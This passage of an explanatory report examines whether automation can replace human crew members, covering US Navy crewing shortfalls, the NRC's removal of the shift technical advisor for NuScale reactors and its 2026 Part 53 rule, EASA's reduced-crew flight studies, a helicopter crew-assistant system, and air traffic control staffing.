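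The tanker had fewer people on its bridge than its company's rules required. But the NTSB thought extra people were unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the tanker's captain couldn't reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid it.

### New throttles and missing sailors

Professional Mariner reports that in August 2019 officials announced the Navy would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in the summer of 2020. The NTSB had asked for destroyers with this system to use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, which would restore the step that needs two people. It also wanted written instructions for moving control between stations, and proof that sailors could do this before they qualified. By then a Navy reform council had put more than 100 recommendations into effect, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big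 Navy for fatal collision* (2019).

The Navy also now requires surface ships to protect sailors' sleep and to use watch schedules that let them work and sleep at about the same times each day. Naval Safety Command describes a tool that estimates how much each sailor's fatigue adds to the risk of an operation. Such a tool might have flagged a lee helmsman who hadn't slept if it had been used before a busy passage.

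Crewing has been harder to fix. According to Longreads' introduction to an investigation of the accident, the Navy had installed the touch-screen system partly to reduce the number of sailors needed to guide the ship safely. If so, a system intended to reduce crewing made it harder to add a sailor when the helmsman needed help.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2024 that the Navy has historically assigned too few people to ships to operate them safely, and that these shortfalls contributed to the fatal collisions of 2017. In November 2023, the date of GAO's most recent count, the fleet needed 84,379 enlisted sailors aboard its ships and submarines but had 70,705, about 16% too few (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

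Even these totals don't show whether the sailors aboard can do the work. The Navy measures how many people a ship has ("fill") separately from whether they have the right skills and experience ("fit"). World Ports' *GAO urges U.S. Navy to improve ship crewing data management* explains that the Navy's calculations count some junior sailors as filling posts that need senior ones. The McCain's lee helmsman is a small example of this problem, since on paper the ship had a qualified person for the seat.

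GAO made 11 recommendations for better crewing data. In a separate review of the maintenance that sailors do themselves, GAO asked the Navy to better balance classroom and on-the-job training for junior sailors. The Navy sent more information in August 2025, but GAO still listed that recommendation as open.

Navy crews were still under strain in August 2026. In Military Times' *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (2026), sailors, retired officers and members of Congress said that operations in the war with Iran had worsened the Navy's long-standing shortages of people and maintenance. Leaders disputed accounts of poor conditions aboard the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, whose crew had gone 250 days without a port visit.

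## Nuclear control rooms: an adviser added, then replaced

The sailor who came to help the McCain's helmsman had to take over controls in the middle of the trouble. After an accident in 1979, American nuclear regulators added a different kind of helper to control rooms, an adviser with engineering training who is already on shift when trouble starts and does not operate the controls. In 2021 they agreed that one new design of power station could run without this adviser. They examined the job piece by piece to decide this, so the case is a useful test of how much of a colleague's work a machine can do.

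### Someone to think while others act

After studying the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that crews needed to get better at recognising, diagnosing and handling abnormal events. The plan that followed included staffing measures because, according to the NRC's *Task I.A*, complex disturbances in a plant place high demands on the operators. One of these measures required every nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980.

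As the NRC's executive director, Doane (2021) described the history of the adviser's job to the commissioners in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*. The adviser needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves when something goes wrong. In an abnormal event, the adviser reported to the shift supervisor, helped work out what was happening and suggested what to do. Under NRC guidance, advisers were to have "no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations".

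Much of the adviser's work in an emergency is checking the critical safety functions, the few things a plant must keep doing to stay safe. In most plants, the adviser has to read several separate instruments to find the state of each function. The adviser also helps the supervisor choose the right procedure, judge whether equipment still meets the terms of the plant's licence, and decide whether to activate the emergency plan.

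The NRC wanted the adviser to provide engineering knowledge and an independent check. It deliberately gave the adviser no authority, and an adviser who is not allowed to touch the controls adds little capacity for operating the plant.

### An interim measure that stayed

The NRC meant the adviser's job to be temporary. Under its 1980 guidance, plants might drop the adviser once they had better-qualified supervisors and senior operators and had acceptably upgraded the displays and controls. On this view, the adviser compensated for shortcomings in the crew's knowledge and the control room's design, both of which could be fixed permanently. But the NRC never specified how much improvement would be enough.

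Training and displays did improve. The NRC raised the pass mark for operators' written exams, made more use of simulators, and required a display of the plant's safety status. In 1985 the commissioners acknowledged that crews had become better at diagnosing accidents but kept the adviser. In 1989 they called the adviser "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff" because the job provided an independent assessment. The NRC's staff still saw a need for the position in 1993, and every operating US power reactor had an adviser on shift in 2021.

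However, the commissioners had become less strict about the adviser's independence. From 1985 a plant could give the adviser's role to one of the senior operators it already had to employ. The commissioners preferred this arrangement, ideally with the shift manager doing both jobs. That keeps an engineer in the control room, but it leaves the shift manager without a separate adviser.

Jesse Ebersole, a member of the expert committee that reviews the NRC's safety work, had objected to the combination in 1984. He thought that a third party's different perspective would have prevented some accidents, even where senior operators had engineering training. An adviser can offer a crew both knowledge and the view of someone outside it, but training can supply only the knowledge.

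### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small reactor, or module, for plants that run up to 12 of them from one control room. The existing rules, written without such plants in mind, required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 people.

*NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report*, a package Shaver (2021) sent to the NRC, contains both NuScale's case for its alternative and the NRC's safety evaluation. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators: a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a shift technical advisor and three reactor operators. The NRC accepted this number after simulator tests.

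NuScale then proposed a crew of three operators with no adviser. One senior operator, licensed to direct others, would be both shift manager and supervisor. The other two would work as reactor operators, and one of them would also need a senior licence. The NRC approved this plan in May 2021.

### Testing a crew in a simulator

The NRC judges a minimum crew by whether it can manage the most demanding tasks under realistic conditions, including several tasks at once. NuScale therefore looked for the hardest conditions its operators might face and built scenarios around them for crews to work through in a simulator of the full control room. It tested the six-person crew in 2016 and the three-person crew in 2019. Each time, two crews each completed three scenarios.

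In 2019 all three scenarios went beyond the accidents that the plant's designers had to plan for:

- One module suffered core damage, which the crew could not prevent whatever it did.
- One module had a severe event of a kind that can occur at low power or during shutdown, while other events occurred on a second module.
- One event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

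NuScale used a randomiser to pick events from a list of high-workload tasks, and added failures of the automation. The operators had done 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator for an earlier test. For this one, they had a short refresher and 30 more hours of simulator practice, which covered only 3 of the 20 test events. NuScale said it had chosen the operators for their availability and location, without regard to past performance.

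During the runs, observers timed the crews' tasks. At set points, the operators rated their workload and answered questions about the plant's state, which measured their situation awareness. The table shows the workload ratings, out of 100.

| | Average | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Shift manager and supervisor | 18 | 11–25 |
| First reactor operator | 21 | 15–28 |
| Second reactor operator | 13 | 10–15 |

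The crews completed every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. They left one administrative task unfinished because they had to deal with a disturbance, a decision the NRC considered sensible. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100% and averaged 97%.

The highest single rating was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario with core damage. The NRC traced it to the scale's frustration component. NuScale had written the scenario so that nothing the crew did would work, and both supervisors said that this was very stressful. Neither a fourth operator nor more automation would have relieved the stress, because it came from the no-win situation rather than from overload.

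### What six runs can establish

Six successes are too few to show that failures would be rare. Even if crews of three failed in 39% of such scenarios, they would get through six independent runs without a failure about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The runs also weren't independent, because only two crews performed them. The tests can still rule out a crew size that is plainly too small.

A preliminary exercise reveals more about the choice between people and machines because NuScale halved the crew, which the adaptive automation experiments never did. Before the 2019 test, NuScale had the three-person crews run the scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. The smaller crews met all the original criteria, reported generally similar workload, and had the same average situation awareness score, 93%.

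The comparison has weaknesses. The two sets of crews had different training, and NuScale had improved the displays in between. The scenario files were also on a company drive where the operators could have found them, although the NRC thought it unlikely that they had looked. Still, the result makes sense given the workload ratings. NuScale's operators averaged less than 30 out of 100 in scenarios written to strain them, so there was little workload for extra people to relieve.

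This is fairly good evidence that a NuScale crew doesn't need the spare capacity an adviser provides, but weak evidence about whether it needs the adviser's independent check. That check matters most when a crew has settled on a wrong explanation, and these crews, with scores of 90% or more, had evidently understood the situation. To test the check's value, NuScale would have had to lead crews into a plausible mistake and measure how long they took to notice it, with and without an adviser.

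The low ratings also point to underload. If workload is this light when several things go wrong at once, operators must have very little to do on an ordinary night shift. NuScale tested demanding events, so its results don't show how well three people would watch 12 reactors running normally for hours. Bringing back the adviser wouldn't necessarily help with that, since the extra person would be bored too.

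The simulated crews also began each scenario with all three operators in the room, an advantage real crews may lack because the approved plan lets one operator be elsewhere on the site. The NRC asked about this and accepted NuScale's answer that the other two could stabilise the plant and leave less urgent work until the third returned.

### What the number three leaves out

The NRC's approval holds only for a plant that keeps certain features:

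- The safety analysis relies on no operator action in any accident that the plant must by design withstand.
- In worse accidents, only two human actions are important. Both are easy to recognise, and one operator can do either from the control room.
- The displays track the safety functions, rank the alarms, show trends for all the modules, and link directly to the procedures.
- Operators learn the relevant physics and engineering, as well as accident analysis and how to limit damage to a core.

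One of the two actions is adding water when several safety systems have failed. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed for its 2016 test, operators had about 90 minutes to do it.

NuScale also assumed that other people would do some of the work. An unlicensed colleague speaks to outside agencies in an emergency, and a separate centre helps manage maintenance at busy times. The three operators don't serve in the fire brigade. Refuelling has its own staff and needs a further senior operator to supervise it. Because other people do this work, automation accounts for only part of the reduction from 12 operators to three.

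The approval doesn't license any particular plant. A company that wants to use the staffing plan must apply for an exemption and show that its plant meets the conditions. That requirement matters because designs change. When the NRC's staff evaluated a later NuScale design, the US460, its control room wasn't yet complete, and they judged the process NuScale was using to design it.

### Who or what does the adviser's work now

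NuScale had given the adviser 32 tasks. After revising the list, it had 27 left to reassign. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor also had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait.

The table matches the main parts of the job to the replacements that Doane describes.

| The adviser's function | What replaces it at a NuScale plant |
|---|---|
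| Checking the critical safety functions | Continuous automatic monitoring, shown at a glance |
| Helping to choose procedures | Procedures built into the displays, which the system selects from the plant's readings |
| Spotting when to use the emergency plan | A prominent alert, after which the shift manager decides |
| Advising on immediate action in an accident | A plant that needs no operator action for at least 72 hours in the accidents it must withstand |
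| Supplying engineering knowledge | Operator training, and time to call engineers who aren't on shift |
| Giving a second opinion | The second senior operator |

Automatic monitoring is the most convincing replacement for the adviser. A computer can check every safety function on 12 modules without a break, and it won't check less because someone else is checking too. Operators can compare its results with a separate safety display that has its own sensors. Automatic monitoring probably collects readings and detects when one crosses a limit better than an adviser walking between instruments.

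The built-in procedures replace some of the adviser's judgement. They start from symptoms, so a crew can respond to what the readings show without first diagnosing the cause. This works well for events that the procedure writers foresaw. For other events, the NRC's staff relied mainly on the crew having time to telephone an engineer, because nothing in the plant forces a quick decision.

The argument about immediate action is incomplete, because an adviser can also be useful by talking operators out of an action. In 1985 the commissioners defined accident assessment as working out the immediate actions needed during an event. A NuScale plant needs no such actions in the accidents its designers analysed, so the NRC's staff concluded that this part of the policy didn't apply. But operators may still act when they don't need to, and a confused crew might make matters worse.

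Of the adviser's replacements, only the second senior operator is a person. NRC staff who watched recordings of the tests found that this operator had time to help the supervisor. But the two have the same training. The second operator is also running the plant, whereas in 1979 the NRC had kept the adviser away from the controls.

NuScale's treatment of the 17 oversight tasks raises the same difficulty. The company reasoned that removing the adviser would not significantly add to the supervisor's workload, since the supervisor already had these tasks. That is correct about capacity, but the benefit of having two people do the same check is lost when one of them is removed as a duplicate. NuScale replied, in effect, that the second senior operator could still check the supervisor's work.

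### The view from outside the crew

Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee, thought the NRC's staff had dealt with education and workload but not independence. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he accepted the decision for NuScale but argued against treating it as a general rule.

His best evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. Kaarstad and colleagues compared three positions for the adviser in simulated events: at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk with separate displays, and in another room with displays. They saw groupthink, in which a group stops questioning its shared view, in the first two arrangements but not the third. When the adviser was in the control room, the supervisor often used them as an extra operator. Crews liked the help, but giving it made the adviser less independent.

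The Halden finding complicates the case for both sides of the NuScale debate. Sitting with the crew and working on the same problem weakened the adviser at Halden, and NuScale's second senior operator does both. But many advisers in existing plants also work in the control room, and some double as senior operators. If the Halden result holds generally, those advisers may have been less independent than defenders of the role assume.

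Bley reports that the NRC's staff set the Halden finding aside because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiments. He calls the lack of harm luck, and compares the staff's reasoning to that of managers before the Challenger disaster, who were reassured that a damaged seal on earlier space shuttle flights had not failed completely. His point is sound, because a small number of simulated events could easily miss a rare but serious consequence. However, the experiments as he summarises them show only that groupthink occurred, not how often it leads to an accident.

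He also drew on his own career in the US Navy's nuclear ships, where he had noticed that senior officers who watched an incident without taking part often gave the hint that let the crew resolve it. When those officers took over, "things often fell apart". This is one man's recollection, but it supports the decision to keep the adviser away from the controls, and it resembles what went wrong after the captain of the McCain redistributed the work.

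Bley's example from a commercial plant is more ambiguous. In 2010, a fire at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant caused multiple electrical faults. Operators failed to recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast, and they later said that the event had resembled one they knew from the simulator. The training department had also given them wrong information about the effect of resetting a relay. An independent observer might have corrected the crew's misunderstanding. But American plants had been required to have an adviser on shift for thirty years, so one was presumably there. Bley warns that one can rarely conclude from accident reports that another observer would have changed the outcome.

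He nevertheless agreed that NuScale could do without the adviser, mainly because of its approach to shutdowns rather than its displays. NuScale trains operators to shut a module down as soon as it becomes confusing or burdensome and leave it to cool by itself, so they can concentrate on the others. An independent observer is most valuable when a crew is distracted, and shutting down the troublesome module removes a major source of distraction.

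### A forgiving plant and fixed automation

NuScale's automation is fixed rather than adaptive. The computer monitors the safety functions the same way during normal operation and during an accident, regardless of how well the operators are coping.

This avoids several problems of adaptive automation. The system doesn't need a trigger that distinguishes overloaded operators from bored ones, and nobody has to take back a task because a measurement crossed a threshold. Operators still decide whether to shut down a troublesome module, and shutting it down reduces the total amount of work instead of redistributing it.

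Fixed automation was also only part of the case for removing the adviser. The NRC's staff said that better operator training alone would not have justified the change. They relied on training together with the displays and a simple plant that can stay safe for three days without operator action. An older reactor with NuScale's displays would still need its crew to act during some accidents. This explains why the NRC could keep the adviser at other plants for decades after training and displays had improved. It also limits what the NuScale example can prove about automation in ships, cockpits or any other setting where emergencies require a quick response.

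The returned-task problem could still arise if the displays failed. Three people with little recent practice would then have to take over from the computer and monitor up to 12 modules by hand. NuScale's tests included automation failures, and the crews coped with them, but the expert committee wanted operators to rehearse harder ones.

### The committee's advice and the reply

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) supported the three-person crew and the removal of the adviser. The committee called the change a major departure from the approach of previous decades and warned that it could set a strong precedent. It qualified its support with two suggestions.

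It recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the minimum crew while a first plant starts up and rises to full power, until its operators have experience running several modules. This is a reasonable compromise because surprises are most likely at a new plant, and the people who wrote the procedures and built the simulator have had the least chance to discover what they left out.

The committee also cautioned that operators might become over-confident in the computer-driven displays. It asked for drills in which the displays fail completely and others in which they fail partially and confusingly. A partial failure may be the harder test, because everyone notices a blank screen, but three people can all be misled by the same false reading.

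Taylor (2021), in *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter*, replied for the NRC's staff. He agreed with the committee that the crew was adequate and that the NRC should issue its evaluation, and he said the staff would check how any future applicant met the conditions. He answered only the committee's numbered recommendations, which didn't include the suggestion about start-up or the warning about over-confidence. The reply therefore doesn't commit the NRC to requiring either measure.

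Doane expected other companies to ask for crews without an adviser. She said the staff would consider each request separately, looking at the plant, its displays, the proposed crew and test results. Five years later the NRC had a general rule that addresses many of the same issues.

### The 2026 rule for advanced reactors

In March 2026 the NRC announced the final version of Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), it is the agency's first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. Older rules were developed for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. The NRC (2026) counted 915 comments on the proposed rule in 152 submissions. Some critics had found earlier drafts too rigid.

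The rule's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, divide plants into two classes. A plant whose design meets a set of technical and operating criteria is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". As the names suggest, the classes differ in how much they depend on people to limit the effects of an accident.

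The detailed duties are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. Each applicant must submit a staffing plan for the NRC to approve, and the requirements differ by class:

- For an interaction-dependent plant, the applicant proposes the numbers, positions and qualifications of its operators. It must explain why they are sufficient to maintain the plant's safety functions, and support this with human factors analyses and assessments.
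- For a self-reliant plant, the applicant must show that it will have enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually, and that somebody will be responsible for the plant at all times. These operators hold a general licence under separate rules.

The first requirement makes something like NuScale's route the normal one. NuScale had to justify a departure from a fixed staffing table. An applicant under Part 53 instead starts by proposing a crew and giving evidence for it. In both classes of plant, operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working.

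Applicants must also state how they assign each safety function among people, automation, active or passive safety equipment, and the reactor's inherent characteristics. They therefore have to consider the alternatives to an operator together, including designing the plant so that the task is unnecessary, which is sometimes possible.

Part 53 keeps a looser requirement for the engineering knowledge that the adviser provided. Every staffing plan must describe how engineering expertise will be available to the crew in all plant conditions, in case the operators face a situation that their procedures and training don't cover. The expert must be familiar with the plant and have either a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science. The staffing provisions don't require this person to be on shift, watch events as they happen or be independent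 of the crew.

If the expert waits for a call, the operators must first realise that they are facing something unfamiliar. A crew that has confidently misread an event may see no reason to call anyone. An applicant could avoid this problem by having the expert follow the plant's displays from another room. Bley suggested that someone in a plant's technical support centre could do the job, and a separate room worked best at Halden. Part 53 permits this arrangement but does not require it.

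## Flight decks: can automation stand in for the second pilot?

NuScale could use a smaller crew largely because its reactors stay safe while the operators take time to think. Airline pilots have less time. Even so, manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of a long flight, and perhaps eventually for all of it, with automation doing some of the second pilot's work.

European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner would still carry two pilots, but one would rest for part of the cruise while the other flew. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

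The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas, citing advances in technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and industry needs. The national aerospace centres of the Netherlands and Germany did the work and finished their final reports in June 2025. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that for extended minimum-crew operations "an equivalent level of safety" to normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". This conclusion is the researchers' own and doesn't bind EASA.

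The researchers found no proof that a lone pilot is as safe as two, but they did not conclude that a lone pilot is less safe. Manufacturers had told them that new aircraft would have systems to support a lone pilot, but gave few details of how these would work. The researchers therefore had to judge the cockpit without a full description of it.

### A colleague who is asleep

Zon and Roelen went through the events a crew may face, such as a fuel leak or an engine failure, and considered what would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

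Pilots already fly alone at times. Under EASA's guidance, a tired pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes, then needs 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The new arrangement would leave the other pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

The resting pilot would be on board but not immediately useful. People think less clearly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The pilot would also need a briefing, because they would be joining in the middle of the trouble, like the sailor who took over the McCain's throttles. Some events leave no time to recover and be briefed. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Zon and Roelen were unsure whether a sleeping pilot could wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in time.

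Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator to study the effect of waking. Each crew arrived at three in the morning, and the first officer later slept in the cockpit while the captain flew. For three crews, the researchers cut the rest short after 67 minutes by closing the destination airport, and set off an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the fire 40 minutes after it ended.

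The two groups completed the emergency steps equally fast. But one of the three pilots who had just woken up didn't feel fit to act, so the captain dealt with the fire alone and reported that doing so took more effort. Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia is harmless, and this pilot's reaction is a reason to think it isn't.

While they flew alone, the captains reported less workload but more fatigue and boredom than before or after. According to Zon and Roelen, four of the five crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. So the main danger to a lone pilot on an ordinary night may be underload, which automation could worsen by doing even more of the flying.

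### Nine crews and a closed airport

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the other experiment, in which nine crews flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit to rest while the other pilot flew. In one scenario, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed, the second just as the captain got back to his seat. The procedure barred the captain from helping for 15 minutes after the call to wake him.

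The table shows how the pilots who stayed at the controls rated their mental workload, out of 10.

| | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger, before the captain was back on duty | 3.0 | 1 and 8.5 |
| Sick passenger, afterwards | 4.0 | 0 and 8.2 |
| Hydraulic failures, before the captain was back on duty | 7.9 | 0 and 10 |
| Hydraulic failures, afterwards | 6.8 | 0 and 10 |

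Most pilots had little trouble with the sick passenger. The hydraulic failures were much harder, and two pilots gave them the maximum rating, but every pilot carried out the emergency steps correctly. They gave much of the credit to the aircraft, because the autopilot kept working and the displays led them through the checklists. One pilot thought the same failures would have been "really hard" by hand.

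Choosing where to land caused more errors. One pilot diverted to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and recognised his mistake only when he went through the decision with his captain. The captain had missed it at first too, and had asked for a course to Lisbon after returning. In another crew, the captain was the first to choose Lisbon, after missing a notice about the airport.

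In the first case, the second pilot seems to have helped more by giving the other pilot someone to explain his thinking to than by bringing a fresh view of the problem. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that a lone pilot could get part of this benefit by explaining the problem aloud, as programmers sometimes do to a rubber duck. This takes little effort and may help, but they didn't test it.

Two pilots can also agree on a questionable plan. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked. This ruled out every nearby airport and pointed them to London, about an hour further away, while the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether the crews left out reverse thrust by mistake or as a deliberate precaution.

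No crew flew either scenario with both pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors a normal crew would have avoided. The captains' return was also unrealistically easy, because they spent their rest awake in a briefing room or coffee bar.

### Deciding to wake the captain

A lone pilot has to decide when to call for help. When the passenger fell ill, four of the nine pilots woke the captain after the first or second call from the cabin. The other five waited until the fourth call, when a doctor on board wanted the aircraft to land immediately. Those who woke the captain early tended to have less to do alone. Adaptable automation also depends on the operator asking for help in time.

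Almost all the pilots mentioned social pressure not to wake a colleague without a good reason, and first officers felt it more when that colleague was the captain. Some also worried that if airlines came to depend on these rests to stay within the legal limits on working hours, ending a rest early might mean that the flight couldn't reach its destination.

Once back in their seats, five of the nine captains stepped in before the 15 minutes were up in the passenger scenario, and six did in the hydraulic one. A real captain who did this might still be groggy, and Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. But waiting for the captain can also be dangerous. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland with failed hydraulics so that his captain could join the decision, while the alternatives in Britain got further away.

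### When the only pilot awake is ill

A second pilot can notice that the first is unwell and take over. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In scheduled airline flying, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. In charter and similar flying, there were 32 cases and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot.

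Those charter aircraft lacked today's automation, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a modern airliner. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if a passenger presses a button. But on an airliner with a closed cockpit door, something has to detect the problem first.

In an older simulator study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation, and sometimes as long as four minutes. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could detect it as well as a colleague. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses or changing light, and software that looks for odd control inputs has little data during a quiet cruise, when a healthy pilot may make none for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might come too late or miss confused behaviour, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

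The milder cases matter because they seem to be much more common. In the programme's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the figure is rough. It still suggests that sudden collapse is only a small part of what the second pilot guards against.

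The lone pilot also can't leave the seat. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks. If the pilot can't wait, a colleague who may still be half asleep has to take over.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck argue that if the pilot were alone in the cockpit, the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land almost entirely by itself. The pilot would then mostly monitor it, and would have to make a sudden decision when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge criticised this arrangement in 1983.

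A ground operator could do part of the second pilot's job. But an operator watching several flights might also be bored until an emergency, and would depend on a secure radio link. Giving each flight its own ground operator would avoid dividing the operator's attention, but would save no staff.

### Where the proposals stand

EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before the final reports came out, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the reports, it paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants to see in cockpits before it reconsiders, including systems that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that by September 2025 EASA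 had no timetable for changing the rules and described single-pilot airliners as "not foreseeable in the next decade". The title overstates EASA's position, since EASA has paused its work and not ruled out such operations.

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle the cruise, if airlines add new procedures and training. In 2022, Airbus's design aims for such aircraft included detecting drowsiness and helping the pilot deal with failures. It later acknowledged the 2025 findings and spoke of "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", without specifying how many pilots there would be. According to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), Airbus was likely to continue its research.

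IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation should make two pilots safer and can't make up for a missing one. Its concerns closely match the programme's findings and also include security. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, called the findings a "reality check" but warned that the motives for cutting crews remained. Simons and Maher (2025) write in an aerospace medicine journal that studies of long flights with extra pilots can't predict how monotony affects a lone pilot.

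Pilots' unions and aircraft manufacturers both have a stake in whether automation replaces the second pilot, since it affects jobs and aircraft sales. The commercial case for doing so is weaker than it looks. Zon and Roelen expected new costs for equipment and training but no clear saving, assuming that the limits on flying hours stayed the same.

### An artificial crew member

The manufacturers have published little about their systems, but Brand and Schulte describe in detail their artificial crew member for military helicopters. They call it an associate and designed it for crews that also direct several drones. One pilot flies, while the commander plans the mission and manages the drones.

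It estimates workload in four steps:

1. From a stored model of the crew's possible tasks, it works out which ones the mission requires.
2. It infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control movements, speech and where the pilot is looking.
3. It looks up eight figures for each task, which represent demands on sight, hearing, thought, hands and voice. It then combines them, with extra weight where two tasks compete for the same resource.
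4. It repeats the calculation for upcoming tasks, so it can predict a peak before the crew reaches it.

A neglected task, a workload peak or a sudden event such as a new threat can trigger the associate's help. If the crew isn't already working on the problem but has capacity to spare, the associate alerts them with a message. If the problem would overload them, the associate simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't cope and the risk is high.

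This distinguishes a lapse from an overload better than the triggers in the earlier experiments did. The crew gets a reminder if it is inattentive and relief if it is overloaded. But the figures for each task are stored in advance, so the estimated peak in demand is the same whether the pilot is fresh or exhausted. A drowsy pilot on a quiet flight might get a message even though he needs to be replaced.

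In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy flying and checking his position, and hadn't started the checklist that would switch on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate completed it for him, and he rated the help 6 out of 7 for how well it suited the situation.

Brand and Schulte tested the associate with trained military helicopter pilots in a simulator, but don't state how many. The pilots reviewed 45 of its interventions and found 87% of them useful. They thought the timing was right in 78%, and the kind of help was clear in the same share. In a real cockpit, it would be a serious weakness if the crew were unsure what the associate was doing in about one intervention in five.

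There were no flights without the associate, so nobody knows how much it changed errors or workload. Brand and Schulte say the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. This is a convincing example of a useful check, although a pilot might have noticed in the last seconds that the gear was still up.

### What the second pilot supplies

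The best evidence that automation can replace a second pilot concerns the capacity to handle workload. In the A350, one pilot with a working autopilot could handle two hydraulic failures, though some pilots were at their limit. The associate is designed to relieve such peaks in workload, but it was tested with two-person crews, so its trials can't show that one pilot with an associate would do as well as two without it.

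Machines can also do part of the cross-checking. During the hydraulic failures, an alarm immediately alerted one pilot that he had accidentally switched off the autopilot. The associate detected forgotten checklists by comparing what the pilots had done with what they should have done. A planning aid could have warned the crews about Lisbon, and several pilots in the experiment asked for one. Zon and Roelen think such checks will work for predictable tasks but not for every decision.

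The advantage of a human colleague over an automatic check is surprisingly uncertain. Skitka's paired students followed as many wrong instructions from automation as students working alone did, and the captain of the Lisbon flight initially repeated his colleague's mistake. None of this research measured how many errors two pilots catch compared with one pilot and an automatic check.

The accident figures from the 1980s show that having a second pilot is clearly safer when one pilot collapses. Automatic landing could reduce that advantage if the aircraft can reliably detect when it is needed. The associate was not tested on this because its pilots were healthy.

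Taking control from someone who is conscious but wrong is harder, because it requires judging who is right. The pilot who had chosen Lisbon could explain his reasons and change his mind, so his captain didn't need to overrule him. An automatic system with the power to overrule him would also have to leave him in control when he was right and its own information was out of date. Neither the European experiments nor the helicopter trials tested whether a system could do that.

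## Air traffic control: splitting the work or adapting the tools

Air traffic control already adapts its staffing to the traffic during a shift, which an airline can't do for a flight crew in the air. A control tower can call a controller back from a break, for example. Researchers have also built tools that give a controller more help when traffic or brain signals suggest overload, so the two remedies are direct alternatives here.

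### Opening and combining positions

A control tower divides its work into positions. At Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, a local controller separates aeroplanes landing and taking off, a helicopter controller keeps helicopters clear of them, and an assistant watches for conflicts. The centres that handle aircraft between airports divide the airspace into sectors. A supervisor can open another position or split a sector in two when traffic builds up, and combine them again when it falls.

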